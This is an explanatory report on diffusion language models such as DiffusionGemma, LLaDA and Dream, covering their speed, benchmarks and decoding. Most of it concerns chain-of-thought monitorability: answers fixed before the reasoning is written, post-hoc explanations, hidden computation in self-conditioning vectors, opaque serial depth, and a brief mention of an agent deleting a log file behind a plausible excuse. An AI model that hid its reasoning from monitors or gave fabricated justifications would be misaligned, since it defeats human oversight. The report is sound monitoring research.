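Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, a fast diffusion model, in May 2025. In June 2026 it released a different one, DiffusionGemma, that anyone can download. Outsiders can record every step of DiffusionGemma's text generation, which they cannot do with Mercury. Google acknowledges that the model gives up quality for speed, and that its speed advantage shrinks when many people share a chip. Both limits affect where diffusion is likely to replace token-by-token reasoning.

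### The 2025 preview

Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion only briefly at its I/O developer conference. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that the model produced between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens per second. Google's *Gemini Diffusion* page gives an average of 1,479, excluding a fixed overhead of 0.84 seconds per response. For a short answer of 500 tokens, this overhead would raise the total time from 0.34 to 1.18 seconds and lower the speed to about 424 tokens per second. VentureBeat saw speeds of 600 to 1,300 tokens per second when it tried the preview, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 857.

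Google compared Gemini Diffusion with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its small autoregressive models. The two were roughly level on most coding tests, but Gemini Diffusion scored lower on graduate-level science questions (40.4% against 56.5%) and on a hard reasoning test (15% against 21%). Those lower scores seem to conflict with Google DeepMind researcher Brendan O'Donoghue's claim to VentureBeat that the benchmark gap between diffusion and autoregression was "essentially closed" at small sizes.

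Willison (2026) writes in *DiffusionGemma* that Google made no further announcements about Gemini Diffusion until the company's diffusion research reappeared a year later in the open release.

### An open model built from Gemma 4

Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The company built it from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model released in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026). The model has about 26 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 3.8 billion for any one token because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. A compressed version fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

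Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-stage conversion that used less than 10% as many training tokens as the original model. In the first stage, the model learned to restore 256-token blocks of text in which random tokens had replaced some of the real ones. The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers, with training to reach those answers in fewer denoising steps. This stage raised output from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20.

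The second stage also shortened the model's responses by almost half. On seven tests with reasoning turned on, DiffusionGemma averaged 4,001 tokens per response, while Gemma 4 averaged 7,207. This was a side effect of the training, but it leaves a monitor with less text to read.

At launch, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) claimed in *DiffusionGemma* that the model generated text up to four times faster than an autoregressive one. They reported more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and more than 700 on a consumer graphics card. A Google chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* shows DiffusionGemma at 1,107 tokens per second and Gemma 4 at 303.

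The figure of 303 includes multi-token prediction, an add-on that guesses a few tokens ahead and has the main model check them. Without it, Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* later measured DiffusionGemma at 1,456 tokens per second, 7.1 times as fast as Gemma 4 without the add-on and 4.8 times as fast as Gemma 4 with it. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), which Google co-wrote with the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, reports 1,008 tokens per second on the same type of chip. Willison received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds from a free NVIDIA cloud service, or about 550 per second including all delays.

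Gemma 4 beats DiffusionGemma on 14 of the 15 tests in Google's model card. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam without tools, a set of very hard questions on which DiffusionGemma scored 11.0% and Gemma 4 scored 8.7%. The table gives percentages for six of the other tests. Its middle column, from the technical report, gives the scores when DiffusionGemma generates one token at a time with the same weights. It can still do this because the conversion kept Gemma 4's network design.

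| Test | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, autoregressive | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| Tool use (Tau2, average of three) | 56.2 | 60.4 | 68.2 |
| Questions about images (MMMU Pro) | 54.3 | 63.3 | 73.8 |

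On competition mathematics, changing only the decoding method recovers 15 of the 19 points that DiffusionGemma loses to Gemma 4. The technical report suggests that a developer could use both methods, choosing between them based on how urgent and difficult a request is. They could presumably also choose by risk, and use autoregressive decoding for any task that needs close monitoring.

DiffusionGemma scores low on prompts with images because it sometimes omits the marker that separates its reasoning from its answer. With reasoning turned off, its score rises from 54.3% to 66%. A monitor that relied on the marker to find the reasoning could also misread responses that lack it.

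O'Donoghue and Flennerhag recommend standard Gemma 4 for applications that need maximum quality. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the quality gap between the two models partly to practical choices, including a fairly short conversion, training that favoured speed, and design decisions inherited from an autoregressive model. A model trained for diffusion from the start might therefore do better, but DiffusionGemma's results can't show by how much.

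Google's model card covers safety tests for harmful content, such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, but not monitorability. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a separate study of monitorability the same month. That study is closer to what Korbak and colleagues asked for than anything Inception has published.

### Why sharing a chip shrinks the advantage

When an autoregressive model serves only one user, memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can load the model's weights) limits its speed and leaves much of the chip idle. The chip loads the weights once per pass, however many users it serves. Google says that generating one token for a single user therefore takes nearly as long as generating one for each of 256 users.

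DiffusionGemma gives that idle capacity to one user. On an H100, each Gemma 4 pass takes about 4.9 milliseconds and produces one token. A DiffusionGemma pass involves more arithmetic and takes 13.56 milliseconds, but it yields 19.74 finished tokens on average. To write 1,000 tokens, the two models need:

- **Gemma 4:** 1,000 passes × 4.9 ms ≈ 4.9 seconds
- **DiffusionGemma:** 1,000 ÷ 19.74 ≈ 51 passes × 13.56 ms ≈ 0.7 seconds

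A busy cloud service can fill the idle capacity with other customers instead. For example, suppose a simplified chip can process up to 256 token positions per pass, always in the same time. An autoregressive model uses one position per customer, so a full pass serves 256 customers and finishes 256 tokens. A diffusion model uses all 256 positions for one customer's canvas and finishes about 20 tokens.

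| Customers sharing the chip | Autoregressive tokens per pass | Diffusion tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 256 | 256 | 20 |

In an idealized calculation, diffusion produces 20 times as much text when a chip serves one customer, but only about one-thirteenth as much when it serves 256. Diffusion processes each position about 13 times before the text is finished, which adds little time on an idle chip but a lot on a full one. On real chips, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* found that Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction began to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google had not tuned DiffusionGemma for large numbers of simultaneous requests, so that threshold could change. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag warn that diffusion brings diminishing returns in busy cloud services and can cost more.

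This makes replacement most likely where one person has a chip largely to themselves, such as a programmer running a coding assistant on a desktop computer. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag say that Apple's Macs may not get the same speedup, though, because they have less computing power relative to their memory bandwidth. Someone running a model at home has no cloud provider to monitor its reasoning and would have to set up a monitor themselves.

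Cloud services could still offer diffusion to customers who will pay for quick replies, since sharing a chip among users raises total output without making any one user's text arrive sooner. Mercury already serves this market. Diffusion may also suit agents with long histories, because an autoregressive model rereads its stored record of the conversation for every token, whereas DiffusionGemma reads it once for about 20 tokens. The technical report suggests that this could help agents in particular, but leaves tests under realistic traffic to future work. If the advantage holds, it would favour diffusion for agents, the systems that most need monitoring.

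Developers can also get some of the speed without replacing the autoregressive model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them together in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Multi-token prediction is one version of this. Google reports that DFlash, a system built by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, uses a diffusion model for drafting and made generation 3.13 times faster on average on Google's own chips. The main model still determines the final tokens in reading order, so this use of diffusion poses much less risk to monitoring than a full replacement would.

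Other large developers have experimented with diffusion. ByteDance introduced Seed Diffusion in 2025, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion can write autoregressively, by diffusion, or by drafting with diffusion and checking autoregressively. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* measured a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model at only 49 tokens per second in diffusion mode on one H100. LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a 100-billion-parameter model from Ant Group, reached 375 tokens per second on eight newer chips. Both models ran in a less compressed format than DiffusionGemma, which could explain at most a twofold difference in speed. Google still described both Gemini Diffusion and DiffusionGemma as experimental in August 2026, so its releases do not yet amount to a move away from autoregressive reasoning.

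### How DiffusionGemma writes a block of text

DiffusionGemma's sampling loop, the procedure that turns its predictions into text, determines what a developer could record for a monitor. Engels and colleagues and the technical report describe it as follows:

1. **Cache the prompt.** The model processes the prompt once and stores the result. It uses causal attention, which means that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in an ordinary language model.
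2. **Start a random canvas.** The sampler fills 256 positions with random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000. The self-conditioning vectors start at zero.
3. **Predict every position.** The model takes in the canvas, the vectors and the cached prompt. It now uses bidirectional attention, so each position can draw on all the others, including later ones. For every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit.
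4. **Apply a temperature.** The sampler divides the logits by a temperature and converts them to probabilities. The temperature falls in a straight line from 0.8 towards 0.4 over a maximum of 48 steps, which increasingly favours the leading candidates.
5. **Keep the confident tokens.** The sampler draws a candidate for every position, keeps those where the model is most certain, and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
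6. **Pass the probabilities on.** The model computes a new self-conditioning vector for each position and returns to the third step, unless the canvas is ready.

The temperature has a substantial effect. If one token's logit is 1 higher than that of the only other likely token, its probability is about 78% at a temperature of 0.8 and 92% at 0.4. But most canvases finish after 12 to 16 steps, when the temperature has fallen only to about 0.7.

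To decide which tokens to keep, the sampler calculates the entropy of each position, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}$$

Here $p_{i,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. The sampler ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number that satisfies

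$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} H_{(j)} \le 0.1$$

and $H_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest entropy. The limit reduces clashes within a step, because tokens with little uncertainty have little room to conflict.

In the example of Ana's coins, suppose the entropies are 0.01 for "=", 0.03 for "7", 0.05 for "4", 0.20 for "+" and at least 0.60 for the other three positions. The first three total 0.09, which is within the limit, so the sampler also keeps the fourth. That brings the total to 0.29, which is over the limit, so it keeps no more. The canvas now contains "+", "4", "=" and "7", with random tokens everywhere else. All seven positions are open again in the next step, including the one that holds the answer.

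For the self-conditioning vectors, Engels and colleagues give the formula

$$S = \operatorname{softmax}(\ell/\tau)\,W_E$$

where $\ell$ holds the logits, $\tau$ is the temperature and softmax converts scores to probabilities. Each row of the embedding matrix $W_E$ is the vector that represents one token inside the network. The result is an average of token vectors, weighted by probability. If the first position in Ana's sum has a 70% chance of being "5" and a 30% chance of being "3", its vector is 0.7 times the vector for "5" plus 0.3 times the vector for "3". The canvas might show "violin" there. A small extra network transforms the average, and the model adds the result to the vector for "violin" before the next pass.

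In *DiffusionGemma Explained*, Gao rebuilds the model from its published weights and notes that the model could also identify noise tokens by comparing the two inputs. Gao's version passes only the probabilities between steps, because the sampler can draw the next canvas from them. This makes the visible canvas a poor record of an unfinished step for a monitor, since many of its tokens are random and the probabilities contain much more information.

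The loop ends early when the average entropy across the canvas is no more than 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous step. The model then outputs those most likely tokens, not the noisy canvas. It processes the finished block once more with causal attention, adds it to the cache and starts a new random canvas. Twelve denoising steps and one caching pass make 13 passes for 256 tokens, or 19.7 tokens per pass, which agrees with the measured average.

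Early stopping lets DiffusionGemma run more denoising steps on harder text, but it mostly handles hard problems by writing more. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it averaged 9.1 steps per canvas on school mathematics problems and 17.1 on competitive programming, less than twice as many. Its responses were about 13 times as long on the programming problems, at 11,622 tokens compared with 883.

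In practice, the model may not revise its tokens often. Gao examined two prompts and found that the sampler almost never replaced a token it had once kept. Ordinary prose also settled roughly from left to right, while the numbers in a magic-square puzzle did not. Two prompts are too few to establish a general pattern, and the technical report shows that revision does occur. In one test, both models had to state the answer to a sum before explaining it. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation and corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, then −15, and settled on −25 within five steps. Readers can see the wrong guess and the correction in Gemma 4's response, but DiffusionGemma's finished response contains only the right answer and an explanation.

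## LLaDA and Dream: answers fixed before the reasoning is written

LLaDA and Dream, two open masked diffusion models, cannot change an answer once they commit to it, whereas DiffusionGemma could abandon its first guess of −1. Researchers can therefore log the steps at which the answer and the reasoning printed above it became final, and compare them.

Yeom and colleagues published detailed logs of this kind in August 2026. They tested LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 (a version with extra training on preferences) and Dream-7B, which its developers converted from an autoregressive model.

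### Measuring the order

Two numbers summarize each log. The first is the order gap:

$$g = t^* - \tau$$

Here $t^*$ is the median commitment step of the answer's tokens and $\tau$ is the median for the reasoning printed ahead of it, both as fractions of the total number of steps. A response with a negative gap is answer-first. The other number is backfill, the share of reasoning positions that commit after the answer:

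$$b = \frac{|\{i \in R : \tau(i) > t^*\}|}{|R|}$$

$R$ is the set of reasoning positions and $\tau(i)$ is the step at which position $i$ commits. In the example of Ana's coins, the answer commits at step 1 of 4 and the five reasoning tokens commit at a median step of 3, so the order gap is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. All five commit after the answer, so the backfill is 100%. Neither number depends on whether the reasoning is correct.

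To test whether the order of writing matters, Yeom and colleagues ran the models with different decoders. The unrestricted decoder can commit any position on the canvas. Frontier gating can commit only the leftmost blank and the 15 positions after it, so it can't commit an answer at the end until nearly all of the reasoning is written. In most tests the canvas had 512 positions and the decoder committed one token per step. The differences below therefore come from the order of writing, not from clashes between tokens chosen in the same step.

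### Grade-school problems

On 1,069 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, LLaDA-8B answered first 15.9% of the time when the prompt only specified how to phrase the final answer, and 24.5% of the time when the prompt also included "Let's think step by step". The increase is odd because people use that phrase to get reasoning before an answer. The phrase also added little reasoning. On the first 250 problems, the median response grew only from 277 to 284 tokens, because LLaDA already explained itself 96.4% of the time under the shorter prompt.

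The phrase also made accuracy more dependent on the decoder:

| Prompt | Unrestricted | Frontier gating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format only | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| Answer format and "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% |

Frontier gating helped most when the answer had come first. Under the shorter prompt, it corrected 59.5% of the wrong answer-first responses and 16.4% of the other wrong responses. This doesn't prove that answering first caused the errors, because hard problems might cause both early answers and errors. The answer-first rate rose from 4.5% on the problems with the fewest solution steps to 41.1% on those with the most.

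### Competition problems and the length of the canvas

LLaDA-8B answered first far more often on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With 512 positions, it did so in 73.9% of its responses. The model typically committed the answer 23% of the way through decoding and the median reasoning token 50% of the way through. The answer-first rate was 36.4% at the easiest level and 92.2% at the hardest.

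That trend runs against Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, which holds that a model must write out its working before it can answer hard problems. But LLaDA-8B is a weak test because it solved only 27.5% of these problems with the unrestricted decoder, and a model can commit early to an answer it has not worked out.

The amount of backfill depended heavily on canvas length. In the table, the gain is the accuracy with frontier gating minus the accuracy with unrestricted decoding, in percentage points.

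| Model | Canvas | Backfill | Share of canvas filled with reasoning before the answer | Gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 80% | 19% | +9.3 |
| | 512 | 77% | 22% | +8.1 |
| | 768 | 46% | 29% | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 2% | 31% | +0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 256 | 84% | 15% | +13.0 |
| | 512 | 80% | 20% | +6.9 |
| | 1,024 | 6% | 25% | +4.9 |
| Dream-7B | 256 | 2% | 67% | +3.2 |
| | 512 | 2% | 40% | +2.4 |
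| | 1,024 | 1% | 21% | +5.3 |

On canvases of 256 and 512 positions, the two LLaDA models wrote 77% to 84% of their reasoning after the answer. With 1,024 positions, this fell to 2% and 6%. LLaDA-8B committed roughly 50 reasoning tokens before its answer on the shortest canvas and 320 on the longest. These figures are for a typical response, but responses varied widely. Even with 1,024 positions, 43% of LLaDA-8B's responses had at least 10% backfill.

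For LLaDA-8B, the benefit of gating almost disappeared when the backfill did. This suggests that much of the harm came from using space in a short canvas for text that could no longer affect the answer.

Dream-7B hardly backfilled at any length. Its conversion from an autoregressive model may have left it with a tendency to reason before answering, although it also differs from LLaDA in design, data and later training. DiffusionGemma was also converted, so its behavior may be closer to Dream's than to LLaDA's. Gating still raised Dream's accuracy a little, which backfill cannot explain. The gain arose partly because 54 of Dream's unrestricted responses on the longest canvas ran on until they filled it, and all of them were wrong. Without such responses, the gains shrink to between 1.0 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

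### Holding the answer back

To test for cause and effect, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions. They set aside 280 positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer letter. In one condition, they blocked the answer position until step 140, about halfway through. In another, they blocked a reasoning position that would otherwise have committed at almost the same time as the answer. If delaying any early token helped, the two conditions would do equally well.

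| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped more on all three models, so committing to it early does cause some errors. But the delay changed LLaDA-8B's chosen letter in only 7.2% of cases. In the rest, the model gave the same answer with at least half of its reasoning written as it had with almost none.

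The reserved position also changed the order of writing. Dream's answer typically committed 42% of the way through ordinary MATH responses, but Dream filled the reserved position within about two steps. AI agents often write their actions in fixed formats, with a labelled field for the tool or command. Yeom and colleagues did not test agents, but if such a field works like the reserved letter, an agent's action might commit early even in a model that normally reasons first. On two sets of Python problems, where the answer is hard to separate from the working, gating made no measurable difference.

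Small decoder settings can matter more than any of this. LLaDA's released decoder holds back the tokens that mark the end of a response. When the researchers turned this off, 90.8% of the model's GSM8K responses were answers with essentially no reasoning.

### Reasoning that settles before the answer

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, appear to report the opposite. They told models to print the answer before the explanation, which forces an autoregressive model to answer with no written working. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 67% for the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and 46% for Dream-7B, but only 2% for LLaDA-8B. They conclude that LLaDA can settle its reasoning before its answer, even when it prints the answer first.

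Their explanation is that a model has little confidence in a hard answer, so the decoder leaves it blank and commits easier tokens first. To test this, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 problems in which a model has to find numbers hidden in a long passage and combine them in a formula. LLaDA had 256 steps to fill 256 positions. The table shows the average step at which it completed the answer with its usual confidence-based decoder and with one that fills blanks strictly from left to right.

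| Formula | Confidence order | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

The confidence-based decoder filled in harder answers later. But LLaDA solved only one of the 109 problems with the hardest formula, so the delay on those problems, which was the longest, is not evidence of successful reasoning.

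The two studies agree more closely than they seem to. On MATH-500, Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA completed its answer between steps 49 and 73 of 256 on average, depending on difficulty, which is 19% to 29% of the way through. Yeom and colleagues found a figure of 23% when the answer came at the end of the response. LLaDA therefore seems to commit to its answer at about the same point wherever the answer appears in the response, which is late for an answer printed first but early for one printed last. The canvases differed in length, so the match may be partly coincidence.

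The researchers also measured different things. Yeom and colleagues recorded when reasoning tokens committed, while Yu and colleagues also examined the model's candidates for positions that were still blank. A candidate can be right many steps before the decoder keeps it, so reasoning can settle in the candidates before the answer commits and still reach the canvas after it.

Yu and colleagues found two conditions that weaken the effect. If the answer is about as easy as the working, as with X + Y − Z, the decoder doesn't tend to fill in the working first. LLaDA's accuracy on those problems stopped improving at about 55% after step 20. Longer canvases also made it harder for the model to tell easy tokens from hard ones. Yeom and colleagues saw the reverse, but this comparison was between 64 and 256 positions, on problems that need little writing.

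### Explanations written to fit an answer

A response from LLaDA shows how an early answer can affect the text written after it. In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA a problem about buying 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The right answer is $64, but LLaDA had written "48" by step 10. By step 20, the canvas ended with "$30 + $18 = 48", and the model then filled in the lines above it. It got $30 by multiplying $5 by 6, although it had just described 8 glasses, and it gave 60% of $5 as $3.60. The explanation supports a wrong answer, but a careful reader could catch both mistakes.

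Reasoning generated after the answer is fixed can also be sound. Horvitz and colleagues took 1,419 GSM8K training problems that LLaDA-8B had got wrong, placed the correct answer at the end of the canvas and let the model fill in the reasoning. Two automated judges rated 38% and 43% of the explanations correct. In one failure, LLaDA calculated that some flour would cost $40 and then stated the answer it had been given, $50.

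The researchers next used a version of LLaDA without instruction training to produce explanations in this way for all 7,473 training problems, then trained the same model on them. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, compared with 64.6% after training on explanations written by people. Reasoning that the model wrote with the answer in view can evidently still be good enough to learn from.

Horvitz and colleagues also tested how early the answer settles. They reserved positions for the answer at the end of the canvas, tracked the entropy of the candidates there, and skipped the rest of the reasoning once the entropy was low enough. For LLaDA, this made generation 1.3 times as fast and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6%. With a looser threshold, LLaDA correctly answered a problem about selling eggs after writing two words of its reasoning, "To determine". With no reasoning at all,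 it got the problem wrong. Dream benefited less from stopping early, with generation 1.1 times as fast and accuracy 3.1 points lower.

### Confident too soon

Some decoders commit the most confident tokens first, on the assumption that confidence shows when a token is ready. Kim and No (2026) tested this assumption in *The Confidence Shortcut* with long additions, where the correct order of calculation is known. In 2,347 + 3,654, for example, the last column, 7 + 4, produces a carry. The next two columns to the left each add up to 9, so they pass the carry along, and it changes the first digit from 5 to 6. A model that checks only nearby columns would confidently write 5.

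Kim and No gave LLaDA-8B 200 additions in which a carry or its absence had to pass through 28 columns. The model solved all 200 when the decoder worked from right to left, but only 183 when it committed the most confident digits first. In 15 of the 17 failures, the digit at the far end of the chain was wrong. The decoder had committed those digits too early, at an average probability of 0.96, while about half of the digits in between were still blank.

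Training a model to suit this kind of decoder can make the problem worse. In much smaller models that Kim and No trained, ordinary random masking led to errors on 0.8% of the additions with the longest chains. Training on partly finished answers chosen by confidence raised this to 9.2%, and giving more weight to tokens that were already easy for the model raised it to 97.4%. All three models were almost perfect on ordinary additions, so a standard test would not have shown the difference.

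On Sudoku puzzles, decoding the most confident tokens first worked better than the other orders that Kim and No tried. Delaying uncertain tokens keeps the model from fixing an answer too early when the problem looks hard to it, but not when the problem only looks easy. This helps explain why the studies of LLaDA seem to disagree.

### What early commitment means for a monitor

These experiments show that in an answer-first response, much of the reasoning text could not have influenced the answer, because it had not yet been generated. This also complicates any test that edits the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. None of the experiments measured how well a monitor catches misbehaviour.

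That reasoning could still be useful to a monitor, as with the agent that deletes a log file, if it gives the model's real motive rather than a plausible excuse. The mistakes in the $48 explanation were easy to spot, but a more capable model would probably make fewer.

Making a model write its reasoning before its answer would not help a monitor that cannot judge the reasoning. In the code-security study by Li and colleagues, the jury unanimously accepted an autoregressive model's claim that certain characters in a string would cause a memory overflow, though two human reviewers rejected it. Across the three models tested, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

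A commitment log also misses calculation inside the network, because the predictions that the decoder discards at each step can influence the ones it keeps. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, trained small models in which each blank received information from the committed tokens but not from the other blanks. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles, so the discarded predictions had evidently helped the models reach correct answers.

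In Yu and colleagues' results on the simplest sums, LLaDA completed its answer at about step 10 and was right nearly every time. The prompt also told it to list the hidden numbers it had found, but its candidates for that list did not become reliable until step 87. The network must have found and added most of the numbers before it had drafted the list. An answer fixed early can therefore come from a sound calculation that left no trace on the canvas. That is reassuring about the answer, but a monitor would see none of the calculation.

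These findings may not carry over to stronger models. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B are small, and the test problems gave them no reason to hide anything. In most of the tests that showed heavy backfill, the whole response also had to fit on one canvas, whereas DiffusionGemma spreads a long response over many canvases.

### Restoring the order, and what it costs

A developer can prevent answer-first writing without retraining the model by limiting which blanks the decoder may fill. Frontier gating restricts the decoder to a window that moves along the text, while semi-autoregressive decoding makes it work in blocks, usually of 32 positions. The model still predicts later positions, but the decoder cannot commit them yet. On MATH-500 with 512 positions, both methods cut LLaDA-8B's answer-first rate from 73.9% to zero, and the decoder typically committed the answer about 95% of the way through.

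This often improves accuracy too, which gives developers a reason to do it whether or not they care about monitoring. Horvitz and colleagues compared three decoding orders on 500 GSM8K problems, with a canvas of 128 positions:

| Decoding order | LLaDA accuracy | Average step of answer | Dream accuracy | Average step of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order | 53.4% | 16.9 | 34.2% | 18.7 |
| Blocks of 32 | 76.8% | 82.8 | 77.6% | 76.3 |
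| Strictly left to right | 79.0% | 84.3 | 76.4% | 78.1 |

Under any-order decoding, Dream often wrote little besides the answer. Its responses averaged 24 tokens, compared with more than 100 under the other two methods. This may explain why its answers came early here but late on MATH-500.

Some tasks are better done out of reading order. Free choice of order raised LLaDA's accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles from 36.1% to 47.6%, and long additions work best from right to left. A developer who restricted the order to help monitoring would lose some accuracy on tasks like these.

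The effect on speed depends on how many tokens the decoder commits at once. Yeom and colleagues found that both restrictions changed the time per step by no more than 1.5%. However, their decoder committed one token per step, which gives up the main advantage of diffusion. A window of 16 positions can yield at most 16 tokens per pass, while DiffusionGemma averages nearly 20. When Yeom and colleagues cut the number of steps, quality fell, and varying the width of the window did not prevent this.

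Decoding in blocks preserves at least some of the speed of parallel decoding. Horvitz and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens and a decoder that commits several confident tokens at once. On GSM8K, this made LLaDA 3.3 times as fast as it was with one token per step, with 79.0% accuracy instead of 79.4%. The speedup on MATH-500 was 2.7 times, and Dream's was 2.2 times on both sets. These speedups are relative to one-token decoding, so they do not show how much faster parallel decoding over the whole canvas would have been.

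Restoring the order also doesn't guarantee that the model used its written reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens in their early-stopping experiment, and the candidate tokens for the answer still often stopped changing before the reasoning was complete. A restricted decoder controls when each token is fixed in the output, but the network's prediction for that token may have settled long before.

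In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) moved some of the reasoning outside the canvas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, and LLaDA-8B received the plan in its prompt. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.6% to 87.2%. Plans with the wrong strategy lowered its accuracy by 16.3 points, so the plans did influence the answers, and a monitor could read them before LLaDA wrote anything. But plans from small Llama models lowered accuracy, and LLaDA's own plans made no difference. The extra model also added about two seconds per problem, more than the 1.7 seconds that Inception advertises for an entire Mercury 2 response.

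## How much hidden serial computation DiffusionGemma can do

Unlike LLaDA, DiffusionGemma could carry a calculation through many denoising steps in its self-conditioning vectors without leaving any trace of it in the finished text. Researchers at Google DeepMind estimate that the maximum length of a hidden calculation is 28.6 times as high as for the autoregressive Gemma 4 if people can't read these vectors, but only 1.1 times as high if they can.

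### Counting the operations that have to happen in order

Korbak and colleagues argued that a Transformer can do only a limited number of calculations in a row before it has to output text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate state.

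Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure serial computation by circuit depth, an idea from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so they add no depth. Counting layers would be simpler but less consistent, because an attention layer, which combines information from many tokens, involves more successive operations than a layer that only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights.

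Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $f$ is the function that the network computes, $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The size limit rules out a circuit that looks up every possible answer in a table. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so researchers measure the depth of a known circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

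Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron finishes with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- **First hidden layer:** each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at once (1). It adds the results in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
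- **Output:** the last neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the results in the same way (2), for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of the hidden layers to eight neurons would raise the depth only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes one more round than adding four. Doubling the number of hidden layers instead would raise it to 17. Real models follow a similar pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which has about 27 times as many parameters.

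Depth matters for safety because serious sabotage takes planning, and under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of any practical size cannot solve certain planning problems. But the theory doesn't establish a depth at which a model becomes dangerous.

To measure opaque serial depth, someone has to mark the points in the circuit that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next. In an ordinary language model, every written token is readable, so this path covers a single forward pass however much the model writes.

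Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide what is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. The other is to look at how the model was trained, because its words should keep their ordinary meanings if training mostly rewarded imitating human writing, but might not if training rewarded usefulness alone.

The choice of readable points strongly affects how depth grows. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of values in each token's vector, and $N$ the number of tokens in the text. $R$ is the number of hidden reasoning steps, $K$ the number of denoising steps, and $C$ the number of positions on the canvas. The formulas leave out constant factors. The first three come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and the last two from Engels and colleagues.

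| Type of model | What people can read | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | Every token | $L(\log N + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | Every token | $(L + N)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning, as in COCONUT | The prompt and the answer | $LR(\log N + \log D)$ |
| Diffusion model | The state after every denoising step | $L(\log N + \log D + \log C)$ |
| Diffusion model | Only the prompt and finished canvases | $KL(\log N + \log D + \log C)$ |

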